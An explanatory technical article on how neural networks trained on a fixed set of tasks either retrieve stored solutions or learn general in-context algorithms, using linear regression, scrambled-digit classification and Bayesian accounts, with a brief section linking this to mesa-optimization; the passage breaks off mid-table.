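# Between Memorizing Training Tasks and Learning a General Algorithm: Retrieval, Interpolation and Mixed Strategies in Neural Networks

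## Training on a fixed set of tasks and testing on new ones

In-context learning is the ability of a neural network to improve its predictions from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Large language models made this ability familiar. A user writes a few worked examples into a prompt, and the model applies the pattern to a new case. The ability comes from training, which covers only some tasks. A network that does well on those tasks may have learned a procedure that works on any task of the kind, or it may have stored a solution for each one and a way to recognize which task it faces. Both networks can perform equally well on the training tasks, and the difference appears only on tasks left out of training.

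In this literature, a task is one rule that generates a whole sequence of examples, such as a linear function or a Markov chain (a table of probabilities for moving from one state to the next). Training tasks are the fixed set of tasks used to generate the training data, and held-out tasks come from outside that set. Task diversity, written M, is the number of distinct training tasks. Some papers use the phrase differently. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, distinguishes the number of tasks of one kind from the number of different kinds, such as linear and quadratic functions.

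### Linear regression as the test case

The standard test case is in-context linear regression with a limited supply of tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew M vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution before training and kept them fixed. Each vector w has d entries and defines one task. Each training sequence uses one of the M vectors, picked at random, with fresh random inputs x and targets y = wᵀx plus a little random noise. The network, a transformer (the architecture behind current language models), reads the pairs in order and predicts each target from the earlier pairs and the current input. The training loss is the squared error averaged over all positions, so the network learns to predict with no earlier examples, with one, with two, and so on.

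In the main experiments, d was 8, each sequence held up to 16 pairs, and the noise had variance 0.25. Training ran for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, or 128 million sequences in all. With M at 1,024, each vector would be used in about 125,000 sequences, every one with new inputs and new noise. Because no sequence repeats, the network could benefit only from storing information about the vectors, not the sequences themselves.

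The experimenter tests the model on the training tasks by generating new sequences from the old vectors, and on held-out tasks by drawing a new vector from the same Gaussian for each sequence.

### The two reference predictors

Regression is appealing because the best possible predictor has an exact formula, which uses a prior and a posterior. The prior gives the probability of each possible task before any examples, and the posterior gives these probabilities after the examples. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying each task's prior probability by the likelihood of the observed targets under that task, then rescaling the results to sum to one. A Bayes-optimal prediction minimizes the expected loss under the posterior.

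For squared error, that prediction is the posterior mean. Write S for the context (the earlier pairs and the current input) and f for the prediction. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2 \mid S\big] = \big(f-\mathbb{E}[y\mid S]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y\mid S).$$

Only the first term depends on f, and it is zero when f equals the mean of y given the context. The noise averages to zero, so this mean is ŵᵀx, where ŵ is the average of all candidate vectors, each weighted by its posterior probability. The two reference predictors differ only in their prior over these vectors.

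Suppose first that the prior puts probability 1/M on each training vector and none anywhere else. With Gaussian noise of variance σ², the estimate after n examples is

$$\hat w_{\text{retrieval}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-w_i^\top x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-w_l^\top x_j)^2\big)}.$$

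The exponent contains the total squared error that vector i makes on the examples so far, so a vector that fits badly loses weight fast. At σ² = 0.25, one extra unit of squared error divides the weight by e², about 7.4. With no examples, all the weights are equal and the estimate is the plain average of the M vectors. After enough examples from a training task, nearly all the weight is on the right vector. Raventós and colleagues call this estimator dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error. A plainer name is "retrieval predictor", because it uses the context to look up a stored vector.

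Now let the prior be the whole Gaussian from which the training vectors came. The sum over vectors becomes an integral, and the posterior is again a Gaussian, whose mean is also its peak. The peak is the vector w that minimizes ‖y − Xw‖² + σ²‖w‖², where the rows of X are the inputs so far and y lists their targets. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$\hat w_{\text{ridge}}=(X^\top X+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}X^\top y.$$

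This is ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a penalty on long vectors. Because of the penalty, the estimate starts at zero, and the formula still works when there are fewer examples than dimensions, where least squares has no unique answer. Ridge is the generalizing predictor in this set-up, and its formula does not use the M training vectors.

Each formula is optimal on average for one source of tasks. The retrieval predictor's prior matches the training distribution, which draws each of the M vectors with equal probability, so no other predictor has a lower expected training loss. Held-out tasks come from the Gaussian, and ridge has the lowest expected loss on them. If a particular held-out vector happens to lie very close to a training vector, though, the retrieval predictor may well do better on it while the context is short.

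On a typical held-out task with small M, however, the retrieval predictor fails no matter how long the context is. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a task with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language models, arguing that a posterior over tasks cannot directly select one that had no probability in pretraining. The two predictors become more similar as M increases, because a dense enough set of training vectors approximates the Gaussian. But the region these vectors must cover grows exponentially with d, so the required M is enormous when d is large.

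Generalization looks odd here because the retrieval predictor minimizes the training loss at every finite M. Turnbull and Simon (2026), who work with the same two formulas in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, call it "rather paradoxical". Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) state in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* that, with unlimited data and training time, a sufficiently expressive and well-optimized model must converge to the specialised predictor, their name for the retrieval predictor. A network that behaves like ridge after training on finitely many tasks has therefore stopped short of its training optimum. The transformers of Raventós and colleagues did so, coming close to ridge once M reached the tens of thousands. Turnbull and Simon, whose theory concerns a simpler class of models called kernel machines, regard the generalizing solution as an underfitted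 version of the memorizing one.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) extends the same pair of predictors beyond regression to any set of tasks drawn from a known distribution. The "memorizing" predictor has a discrete prior over the training tasks, and the "generalizing" predictor has a continuous prior over the distribution behind them. The paper also shows that several others had described this contrast under different names.

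Where retrieval applies, it needs less evidence than generalizing does. In Cagnetta and Christensen's setup, each task is a topic, meaning a fixed set of probabilities over a vocabulary of V words, and a document is a series of independent draws from one topic. The context length needed to tell M known topics apart grows only as log M, and beyond that length the remaining uncertainty about the topic shrinks exponentially. Estimating an unknown topic is slower. The generalizing predictor adds one to the count of each word and divides by the new total, and after n words its loss exceeds the unavoidable minimum by about (V − 1)/(2n). With 32 words in the vocabulary and 128 in the context, this is about 0.12 nats per word (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

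Retrieval requires a network to store its training tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) describes this tradeoff for Markov chains. Identifying a known chain takes a shorter sequence than estimating a new one, but the network has to encode every chain in its weights. For regression with 1,024 vectors of eight entries each, retrieval requires storing 8,192 numbers, while ridge regression doesn't need any of them.

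### From pure memorization to full generalization

Pure memorization is a more extreme form of memorizing than retrieval, because the network answers from its weights alone and gains nothing from the examples in the context. It can succeed only if the task can be identified from the query alone. This was possible in the experiments of *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), where each task scrambled a set of images with its own random projection and shuffled the class labels. Pure memorization was the first of three phases observed there as the number of tasks grew. In the regression set-up, the inputs have the same distribution under every task, so the query gives no clue to the task. Without using the examples, the network can do no better than answer with the average of the M vectors, which is a poor answer unless M is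 1.

At the opposite end, full generalization means that a network does as well on held-out tasks as the generalizing predictor does, and improves at the same rate as examples are added. Kirsch and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which a mapping from examples and a query to a prediction counts as a learning algorithm only if its predictions improve as examples accumulate, and as general-purpose only if they do so on significantly different tasks, such as an image dataset absent from training. Ridge regression would not pass a comparably broad test, because its optimality covers linear rules with Gaussian vectors but does not cover quadratic rules, so a claim that a learner is general needs to specify the range of tasks.

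Several strategies lie between memorizing the training tasks and learning a general algorithm. A network that uses retrieval infers from the context which training task is active and applies the stored solution. A network that interpolates combines stored tasks when the context fits none of them exactly, so its answers lie between theirs. A network can also learn to solve new tasks, but only within a familiar family. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested for this limit in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* by training transformers on regression vectors from one cap of a sphere and checking whether they could fit vectors from the rest of it. Finally, a network can blend strategies by outputting a weighted average of what two or more of them would predict on the same input.

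In the original papers, "memorization" usually means retrieval. The term can mislead readers because retrieval also learns from its context. Its predictions on training tasks improve with every example, so this improvement cannot distinguish retrieval from ridge regression.

### A one-dimensional example

With one dimension and two training tasks, the calculation is simple enough to check by hand. The training tasks are w = −1 and w = +1, so y is either −x or x, and the held-out task is w = 0.2. Both predictors assume noise of variance 0.25, as in the experiments above, but the labels in this example are exactly 0.2x, so random noise doesn't affect the result. The context has n examples whose squared inputs sum to n, the expected total for standard Gaussian inputs.

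For any candidate w, the total squared error on the context is then n(0.2 − w)². This is 0.64n for the task w = +1 and 1.44n for w = −1. Neither task is right, but w = +1 fits better, and the gap between their errors grows with each example.

Before the first example, the retrieval predictor averages −1 and +1 to get zero, and ridge also starts at zero. After n examples, ridge estimates w as 0.2n/(n + 0.25), which is 0.16 after one example and about 0.19 after five, and approaches 0.2 as n grows. The retrieval predictor's estimate is always a weighted average of −1 and +1.

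### The link to learned optimizers

The distinction matters for an older question in AI safety, whether training can produce a network that itself runs an optimization algorithm. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, named such a network a mesa-optimizer. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Whether a network qualifies therefore depends on its internal structure rather than its performance, and a table that holds the right output for every input does not qualify. They also used a toy model to argue that a more diverse set of situations favours optimization at run time over stored responses. Effort spent tuning stored responses has to be spread over all N situations the system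 may meet, while optimization at run time goes entirely to the current one, so its advantage grows with N. A network that picks from M stored vectors is close to the table, though scoring M candidates against the context is arguably a small search. A network that fits a fresh vector to each context is a better candidate for a mesa-optimizer. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed that transformers do this by gradient descent on an implicit loss as they process the input, and *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) put forward this hypothesis for next-token prediction under the name mesa-optimization. Success on held-out tasks does not show that a network is a mesa-optimizer, because it could be using ridge regression, which has a closed formula and needs no search. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024)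 proves that training leads to one step of gradient descent under a certain condition on the data, but that in general it does not lead to plain gradient descent on the least-squares problem. Failure on held-out tasks is easier to interpret. If a network only retrieves stored solutions, its competence on the training tasks is no evidence that it has learned to fit new ones.

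## Recognizing a training task and retrieving its solution

A network using retrieval infers from its context which training task it faces and applies the solution it has stored for that task. Examples in the context therefore improve its performance on training tasks but not on held-out tasks, for which it has no stored solution. By contrast, examples help a network that purely memorizes on neither kind of task, and they help a general learner on both.

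Kirsch and colleagues used these contrasts to classify algorithms by how much they learn and how much they generalize. An algorithm learns if its predictions improve with more examples, and it generalizes if it does well on inputs, tasks or datasets absent from training. An algorithm can have both properties, only one of them, or neither, which gives four cases.

| Strategy | Name in Kirsch and colleagues | On training tasks | On held-out tasks |
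| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure memorization | Task memorization | Good from the first prediction | Poor throughout |
| Retrieval | Task identification | Improves with examples | Poor, except on tasks very similar to training tasks |
| Zero-shot generalization | Zero-shot generalization | Good from the first prediction | Good from the first prediction |
| General learning | General-purpose learning algorithm | Improves with examples | Improves with examples |

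Zero-shot generalization requires that the query alone determine the right answer, even on a new task.

### Three phases on scrambled digits

Kirsch and colleagues looked for these strategies in transformers trained on tasks made from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. To make a task, they drew a random matrix, multiplied every image (as a list of pixel values) by it, and shuffled which label went with which digit. The matrix and the shuffle stayed fixed within a task. Multiplying by the matrix destroys the image's spatial layout, so a network can't rely on what a seven looks like. The shuffle means that a seven may be labeled 2 in one task and 9 in another.

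They drew a fixed set of such tasks and trained a transformer on sequences of 100 images, with each sequence drawn from a single task. The transformer had to predict each image's label from the earlier images and their labels. The loss summed the errors over all positions, as in the regression experiments. Test sequences used images not seen in training, even when the task was a training task.

Kirsch and colleagues mainly measured the accuracy of the last prediction in a sequence minus the accuracy of the first. They did this on training tasks, on held-out tasks with a new matrix and a new shuffle of MNIST, and on held-out tasks made from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. They repeated the whole procedure with different numbers of training tasks.

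With few training tasks, the transformer memorized every task and needed no examples, so its accuracy did not rise within a sequence. With more tasks, accuracy did rise within a sequence, but only on the training tasks, as expected from retrieval. With even more, it also rose on held-out MNIST tasks and on Fashion-MNIST. Kirsch and colleagues needed at least 2¹³ (8,192) training tasks to get this general learning, although near the boundary, runs with the same number of tasks could end up either memorizing or generalizing.

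A network that guesses at random throughout can also show a difference of zero between its last and first predictions, so a zero indicates memorization only if accuracy on the training tasks is high. Success on held-out tasks is easier to interpret because each new task has its own random shuffle of ten labels. No predictor can average better than one correct answer in ten before it sees the first labelled example, so the transformer must have got its information from the context rather than generalizing zero-shot.

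The middle phase fits the definition of retrieval, but the evidence is weaker than in regression. Kirsch and colleagues inferred the strategy from where accuracy rose and did not compare the transformer's predictions with those of a Bayes-optimal baseline. A network that combined several stored solutions more crudely might produce the same three differences.

One experiment tested how general the final phase was. After training on MNIST tasks only, the transformer saw 99 labelled examples of a task and predicted the label of the 100th image. It was right 73.7% of the time on MNIST, 62.2% on Fashion-MNIST and 53.4% on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, two datasets of colour photographs, it scored only 19.4% and 14.6%, where guessing would give about 10%. A classifier that started untrained and took a gradient step after each example did worse on all five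 (70.3%, 50.8%, 37.9%, 14.8% and 10.2%). So the low scores on photographs probably have more to do with how little can be learned from 99 examples than with a return to retrieval.

### Why "memorizing" in regression papers means retrieval

Pure memorization was possible on the scrambled digits because each scrambled image carries traces of the matrix that scrambled it. Kirsch and colleagues confirmed this with a multilayer perceptron that saw one image at a time, with no context. It still learned to label images correctly for many tasks at once, so it must have identified the task from the single image. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size, but it never generalized to held-out tasks.

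Regression with Gaussian inputs offers no such clue, and a network that ignores its examples can do no better than use the average training vector w̄. On task i its expected squared error, beyond the noise, is then ‖wᵢ − w̄‖². For vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, this comes to

$$d\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

on average. With a single task the error is zero, and pure memorization is perfect. With two tasks in eight dimensions it is already 4, which is sixteen times the noise variance of 0.25 used by Raventós and colleagues. With 64 tasks it is about 7.9, hardly better than the 8 that a network would score by answering zero every time.

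When a regression paper reports that a "memorizing" network performs well on more than one task, "memorizing" must mean retrieval. Wurgaft and colleagues equate their memorizing predictor with dMMSE in regression and with what an earlier study of sequence modelling called "retrieval". This predictor improves with examples. Kirsch and colleagues call the same strategy task identification, and use "memorization" for the strategy that ignores the context and so doesn't improve with examples.

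In Wurgaft and colleagues' classification experiments, the memorizing predictor comes close to pure memorization. Each training task is an item with a fixed label. The network sees a series of these pairs, then a noisy copy of one of the items, and must supply its label. A network that has stored the labels can recognize the item and answer without using the other pairs, so Wurgaft and colleagues match the memorizing predictor to what earlier work on classification called "in-weights learning". Readers need to check whether the query identifies the task to know which strategy a paper describes.

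### The two-task example worked through

The one-dimensional example shows what retrieval does with evidence from a task that it has not stored. The set-up is the same as before, with training tasks w = −1 and w = +1. Let the true slope be w\* and the number of examples n. The total squared error of the task +1 is then n(w\* − 1)², and that of −1 is n(w\* + 1)². They differ by 4nw\*, and dividing by 2σ² = 0.5 gives 8nw\* as the logarithm of the ratio between the two posterior weights. The retrieval predictor's estimate is the weight on +1 minus the weight on −1, which works out as

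$$\hat w_{\text{retrieval}}=\tanh(4nw^*),$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to +1. The ridge estimate is nw\*/(n + 0.25).

| Examples | Retrieval, true slope 1 | Ridge, true slope 1 | Retrieval, true slope 0.2 | Ridge, true slope 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.95 | 0.999 | 0.19 |

On the training task, retrieval needs practically only one example because it uses the fact that only two slopes are possible. Ridge would need about 370 examples to come as close to 1 as retrieval does after a single example.

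The same knowledge is false for the held-out task, and more examples make the retrieval predictor worse. Its estimate starts 0.2 away from the truth and moves to 0.46 away after one example and 0.80 after five. Ridge starts from the same estimate and is within 0.01 of the truth after five examples.

Retrieval also becomes just as certain when the true task is not among the training tasks as when it is. The formula depends only on the product nw\*, so five examples with slope 0.2 give the same posterior as one example with slope 1. This happens because Bayes' rule compares the training tasks only with each other, not with the possibility that none of them is right. Over five examples, the task +1 accumulates a squared error of 3.2, while noise of variance 0.25 would account for only 1.25. But −1 accumulates 7.2, and rescaling the weights to sum to one cancels the error that the two tasks share.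 A separate check on the size of the errors could reveal the problem, but the retrieval predictor doesn't have one.

A short context can hide this. For example, if the only input so far is 0.5, the squared inputs sum to 0.25, and retrieval estimates the slope at 0.197 while ridge estimates it at 0.1. Retrieval would look like the better learner, but only because its estimate passes close to 0.2 on the way to 1.

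### Why retrieval settles on the nearest training task

The same holds for any finite set of training vectors in any number of dimensions. Suppose a context comes from a held-out vector w\*, so each target is w\*ᵀx plus noise. Predicting with a training vector wᵢ then gives an error of (w\* − wᵢ)ᵀx plus the noise. With standard Gaussian inputs, the average squared error per example is ‖w\* − wᵢ‖² + σ², the squared distance between the two vectors plus the noise variance.

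Let w_k be the training vector nearest to w\*. Dividing the posterior weight of any other vector by the weight of w_k gives, for a long context,

$$\frac{p_i}{p_k}\approx\exp\!\left(-\frac{n}{2\sigma^2}\Big[\|w^*-w_i\|^2-\|w^*-w_k\|^2\Big]\right).$$

The σ² in the average miss cancels because noise adds the same amount for every candidate. The bracket is positive for every vector that lies farther away than w_k, so the ratio shrinks exponentially with n. The actual inputs and noise differ from their averages, which also shifts the exponent, but these fluctuations grow only like the square root of n, while the main term grows like n. As n grows, all the weight therefore moves to w_k, and the estimate approaches w_k. If several vectors are exactly tied for nearest, additional examples don't consistently favor any one of them.

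From then on, retrieval's squared error stays ‖w\* − w_k‖² above the noise however many examples are added, while ridge's excess error goes to zero. Retrieval reaches this state sooner when the gap in squared distance between the closest and second-closest tasks is larger. At a noise variance of 0.25, the number of examples needed to cut the second-closest task's weight to a thousandth of the closest task's is about 3.5 divided by this gap. In the two-task example the gap is 0.8, so a little over four examples suffice.

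In eight dimensions, the stored vectors can be poor substitutes for a new task's vector. The squared distance between a held-out vector and any given training vector is 16 on average, twice the average squared length of the held-out vector. With only one training task, retrieval would therefore do worse on new tasks than always answering zero. A larger training set helps because retrieval takes the nearest of M vectors, but even the nearest may be far from the held-out vector.

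The "nearest" training task is the one whose predictions differ least from the true task's on typical inputs, which is not always the one with the closest vector. Errors count for more in input directions that vary more. For tasks that generate words or symbols, the corresponding measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-likelihood a candidate loses per observation compared with the true task. Retrieval then settles on the training task with the smallest divergence.

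Real transformers behave this way when the training set is small. When Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on up to about 64 vectors, the models' loss on training tasks closely tracked the retrieval predictor's. On new vectors, their loss was far above ridge's.

### The account of in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference

An early explanation of in-context learning in language models also closely resembles retrieval. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) assumes that each training document has a hidden concept, which determines how likely words are to follow one another. Short biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the concept from the words so far. When a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian",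 both examples are evidence for the same concept, so the model completes "Marie Curie was" with a nationality.

In symbols, the model's prediction is

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\,p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\,d(\text{concept}).$$

This has the same form as the retrieval formula, with concepts in place of regression vectors. The first factor is the prediction under one concept, and the second is that concept's posterior weight. The argument for long prompts is also similar. After n examples, a rival concept's weight relative to that of the concept that generated the prompt has been multiplied by exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example between the rival and that concept. If r settles at a negative value for every rival, the rivals' weights shrink toward zero as the prompt grows, leaving only the concept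 that generated it.

Prompts, however, don't read like natural documents, and most of the proof deals with this difference. In a biography, "German" would be followed by an occupation, not by "Mahatma Gandhi" as the start of the next example. Every join between two examples is improbable under the distribution the model learned, which disturbs the inference. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction still becomes optimal as the number of examples grows, if the evidence inside each example outweighs a bound on the disturbance at the joins. The evidence is a sum of KL divergences over the words in the example, so longer examples help. When some concepts are too close to tell apart, as in a continuous family, they prove only that the remaining error shrinks as the examples get longer.

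They tested the account on a small artificial language with five concepts. The training set had 1,000 documents totaling about ten million tokens, and prompts contained up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, both for transformers and for LSTMs (an older, recurrent type of network). On the longest prompts with a 50-word vocabulary, a 12-layer transformer was right 81% of the time and an LSTM 96%.

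In one variation of the experiment, Xie and colleagues trained on a single concept, and accuracy no longer rose with the number of examples. This makes sense if the context serves only to pick a concept. In another, they drew prompts from five random concepts that were absent from training, and in-context learning failed. The theory doesn't cover this case, because it applies only when the prompt's concept belongs to the training family.

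Five concepts is far fewer than the thousands of tasks that Kirsch and colleagues needed for general learning. The failure on unseen concepts is good evidence that networks retrieve when task diversity is low, but it doesn't show what they would do with ten thousand concepts. Raventós and colleagues started from the framework of Xie and colleagues and found that, in regression, it held at low task diversity but failed at high diversity, where their transformers solved new tasks that a prior over the training tasks excludes.

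The Bayesian account is one of retrieval because it assumes that the prior covers only what appeared in training. Being Bayesian does not by itself imply retrieval, since the same formula with a Gaussian prior gives ridge regression. Even under this assumption, Xie and colleagues suggest that a concept might have separable parts, such as syntax and semantics, so a model could infer a new combination of parts that appeared in training. A Stanford AI Lab post on the framework describes in-context learning as "locating" a concept already learned, but lists performance on unseen tasks among the open problems, since GPT-3 could learn an artificial mapping from sports to animals.

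### Whether retrieval counts as learning

Retrieval arguably counts as "learning" because its predictions on training tasks improve with more examples, which meets the definition of a learning algorithm that Kirsch and colleagues use. The network starts with no information about which of the M tasks it faces and identifies the task from the examples in its context. Ridge regression and retrieval both apply Bayes' rule to the same examples and differ only in the prior, so calling only ridge regression "learning" would need a justification. Wurgaft and colleagues treat the two as different strategies for in-context learning.

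One can object, however, that the solution was already in the weights and the context only identified it. If the task had been missing from the training set, the same examples would not have enabled the network to solve it. Usage in the literature often reflects this view. Xie and colleagues put "learns" in quotation marks when they introduce in-context learning, and *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) classifies their account as "skill recognition". Raventós and colleagues say that in-context learning emerges only when the training tasks are diverse enough for their transformers to solve new ones. By that standard, a retrieval network hasn't acquired in-context learning, even though the context improves its predictions.

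Identifying one of M equally likely tasks takes at most log₂ M bits, or 10 bits for 1,024 tasks. Once the network has extracted those bits from the context, it has nothing more to learn about the task. A ridge estimate has no such limit, because it consists of real numbers that each example can make more precise. It therefore seems sensible to count retrieval as in-context learning in the sense that predictions improve while the weights stay fixed, but not as learning a new task. A verdict on in-context learning is hard to use if it doesn't specify the tasks on which predictions improve. For example, Dickson (2025) reported that a study of language models from Microsoft and the University of York found in-context learning to be learning in a formal sense, but brittle. The brittleness could come from retrieval or from a general procedure that works badly.

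The boundary also depends on how densely the training tasks fill the space of possible tasks. With 1,000 training slopes drawn from a standard Gaussian in one dimension, the slope nearest to 0.2 is typically about 0.001 away. Ridge would need more than 100,000 examples with noise of variance 0.25 to estimate the slope that precisely, so the two predictors would be almost impossible to tell apart at any ordinary context length. In eight dimensions, 1,000 vectors leave wide gaps, which would soon limit a retrieval network's accuracy.

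## Interpolating between training tasks

When a held-out task falls between training tasks, a network could use several of the neighbouring tasks instead of only the nearest one. The literature calls this interpolation, a word that covers three different computations. A network may average training tasks because the examples so far don't determine which one is active. It may treat each stored task as approximate, so that a long context can correct it. Or it may combine stored solutions in whatever proportions best fit the new task. These computations can give nearly the same answer after one or two examples, but their answers diverge as the context grows.

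### Averaging while the evidence is ambiguous

The retrieval predictor averages over the training tasks by construction, but only until the evidence clearly favors one of them. In the two-task example with a true slope of 0.2, its estimate was between the two training slopes after one example and almost +1 after five.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for this average inside small transformers. They trained on three tasks at a time, which were either biased dice, regression vectors or Markov chains. For each task, they took the network's mean activation after a long context and subtracted the overall mean to get a task vector, which encodes the inferred task. They then fitted the activations at earlier positions with a weighted average of the three task vectors, plus a term for the latest token. The fit was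 close in most layers, though noticeably worse in the last two layers for the Markov chains, and the weights followed the exact posterior probabilities as the context grew.

A good fit alone doesn't show that the network uses these mixtures, so Yan and colleagues overwrote them with random ones. The outputs moved toward the predictions implied by the new weights. The KL divergence from those predictions fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for the dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for the Markov chains. This is good evidence that networks do average, but the averaging is a stage of retrieval rather than an alternative to it.

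### A smoothed prior around each training task

A wider prior would let a long context pull the estimate off the stored vectors. Suppose that each stored vector wᵢ is replaced by a Gaussian cloud centred on it, with variance ε² in every direction. The prior then covers the whole space, if only thinly in the gaps. Raventós and colleagues derived the Bayes-optimal estimate under this prior, the smoothed retrieval predictor:

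$$\hat w_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}\beta_i\,m_i,\qquad m_i=A^{-1}\!\left(\frac{X^\top y}{\sigma^2}+\frac{w_i}{\varepsilon^2}\right),\qquad A=\frac{X^\top X}{\sigma^2}+\frac{I}{\varepsilon^2},$$

$$\beta_i\propto\exp\!\left(\tfrac12\,m_i^\top A\,m_i-\frac{\|w_i\|^2}{2\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Here mᵢ is the best estimate if the task came from cloud i, and βᵢ is the posterior probability that it did. Each mᵢ is a ridge estimate that shrinks toward wᵢ instead of zero. With a single cloud at zero and ε = 1, the formula is ridge regression. As ε goes to zero, each mᵢ approaches wᵢ and the formula becomes ordinary retrieval.

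In the one-dimensional example, let the clouds around −1 and +1 have variance 0.1. Each cloud's estimate is then a weighted average of its stored slope and the slope in the data. The stored slope has weight 1/0.1 = 10, and the slope in the data has weight 4 per example, which is one over the noise variance. After five examples, the cloud around +1 gives (10 × 1 + 20 × 0.2)/30, or about 0.47, and the cloud around −1 gives −0.2. The first cloud has a posterior probability of about 94%, so the overall estimate is 0.42. After 20 examples, the two clouds give 0.29 and 0.07, and the overall estimate is 0.28.

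| Examples | Retrieval | Smoothed retrieval | Ridge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.28 | 0.198 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.22 | 0.200 |

Like retrieval, the smoothed predictor first moves away from the true slope, but it then turns back. Its weights on the two clouds level off at about 98% and 2% after the first dozen or so examples. Its estimate still approaches 0.2 because the estimates from both clouds approach that value.

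Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, call these two effects re-weighting and shifting. They analysed training tasks that themselves come from a mixture of Gaussian clouds, so a smoothed predictor is Bayes-optimal for the training data rather than an imperfect memory of it. In their version, each cloud also has its own distribution of inputs, which helps identify the right cloud. Under mild assumptions, re-weighting dominates when there are few examples and the predictor behaves like retrieval, but as examples accumulate, shifting takes over and the predictor learns the new task.

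Lin and Lee use this to explain what they call early ascent, where a language model's error rises over the first few examples and falls later. The table shows a small case of this. The smoothed estimate is off by 0.2 with no examples and by 0.28 after two, and its error only drops below 0.2 after seven. That makes the explanation plausible, although other mechanisms could produce the same curve in a language model.

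Long contexts on held-out tasks distinguish smoothing from retrieval, because the smoothed estimate converges to the new task and the retrieved one does not. Ridge also converges, so distinguishing it from smoothing requires contexts short enough that the stored tasks still influence the smoothed estimate.

### The sweep over task diversity

The founding experiment on these questions is the eight-dimensional regression study by Raventós and colleagues. They trained a separate transformer for each value of M, keeping the total number of training sequences fixed. Each transformer used the GPT-2 architecture with eight layers, two attention heads and 128-dimensional embeddings.

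They compared each network with the two reference predictors by loss and by the mean squared difference between their predictions on the same contexts. The second comparison is more demanding because two predictors can have similar losses and still make different errors.

With more than about 2⁶ (64) training tasks, the networks no longer matched the retrieval predictor on either training or held-out tasks. Their loss was higher than the retrieval predictor's on training tasks but much lower on held-out tasks. As the number of training tasks M grew, the networks' held-out loss also approached that of ridge regression much sooner than the retrieval predictor's did.

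This change in performance was gradual, but Raventós and colleagues identified a threshold, between 2¹⁴ (16,384) and 2¹⁵ (32,768) tasks, above which more training data per task made the network more like ridge regression instead of less. They found a threshold in the same range when they drew the vectors from a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian.

The sweep was repeated with 16 and 32 dimensions, using a larger network, contexts of up to twice the dimension and enough extra noise to keep the signal-to-noise ratio fixed. The threshold number of tasks was roughly 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions, so it about doubled each time the dimension doubled. If a network filled the gaps between training tasks using nearby stored vectors, the threshold would presumably grow exponentially with dimension instead. With 2²⁰ (about a million) tasks, the retrieval predictor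 moved further from ridge as the dimension rose, while the networks stayed close to ridge throughout.

### Testing on paths between training tasks

An average over random new vectors does not show how a network behaves between two particular training tasks. To test this, Raventós and colleagues took pairs of training vectors and moved from one to the other in small steps, testing the network on the vector at each step. The vector at position α is

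$$w_\alpha=\frac{\|w_i\|+\|w_j\|}{2}\cdot\frac{\alpha w_i+(1-\alpha)w_j}{\|\alpha w_i+(1-\alpha)w_j\|},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

The second factor gives the direction, and the first sets the length to the average of the two ends' lengths. Without this correction, vectors in the middle would be too short. For example, the plain midpoint of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is about 30% shorter than either. A shorter vector produces smaller targets, which are easier to predict.

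Each end of the path is a training task, and the midpoint is a new task, usually far from both. If the two training vectors are perpendicular and have the typical length in eight dimensions, √8, the squared distance from the midpoint to each is about 4.7. Once the retrieval predictor selects one of the ends, its excess squared error at the midpoint would also be about 4.7, almost nineteen times the noise variance, unless another stored vector lies closer. Ridge's error does not rise this way between the ends.

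Raventós and colleagues averaged the loss over many pairs at three levels of task diversity.

| Training tasks | Network at the midpoint of the path |
| --- | --- |
| 2⁵ (32) | Matches retrieval and does worse than ridge |
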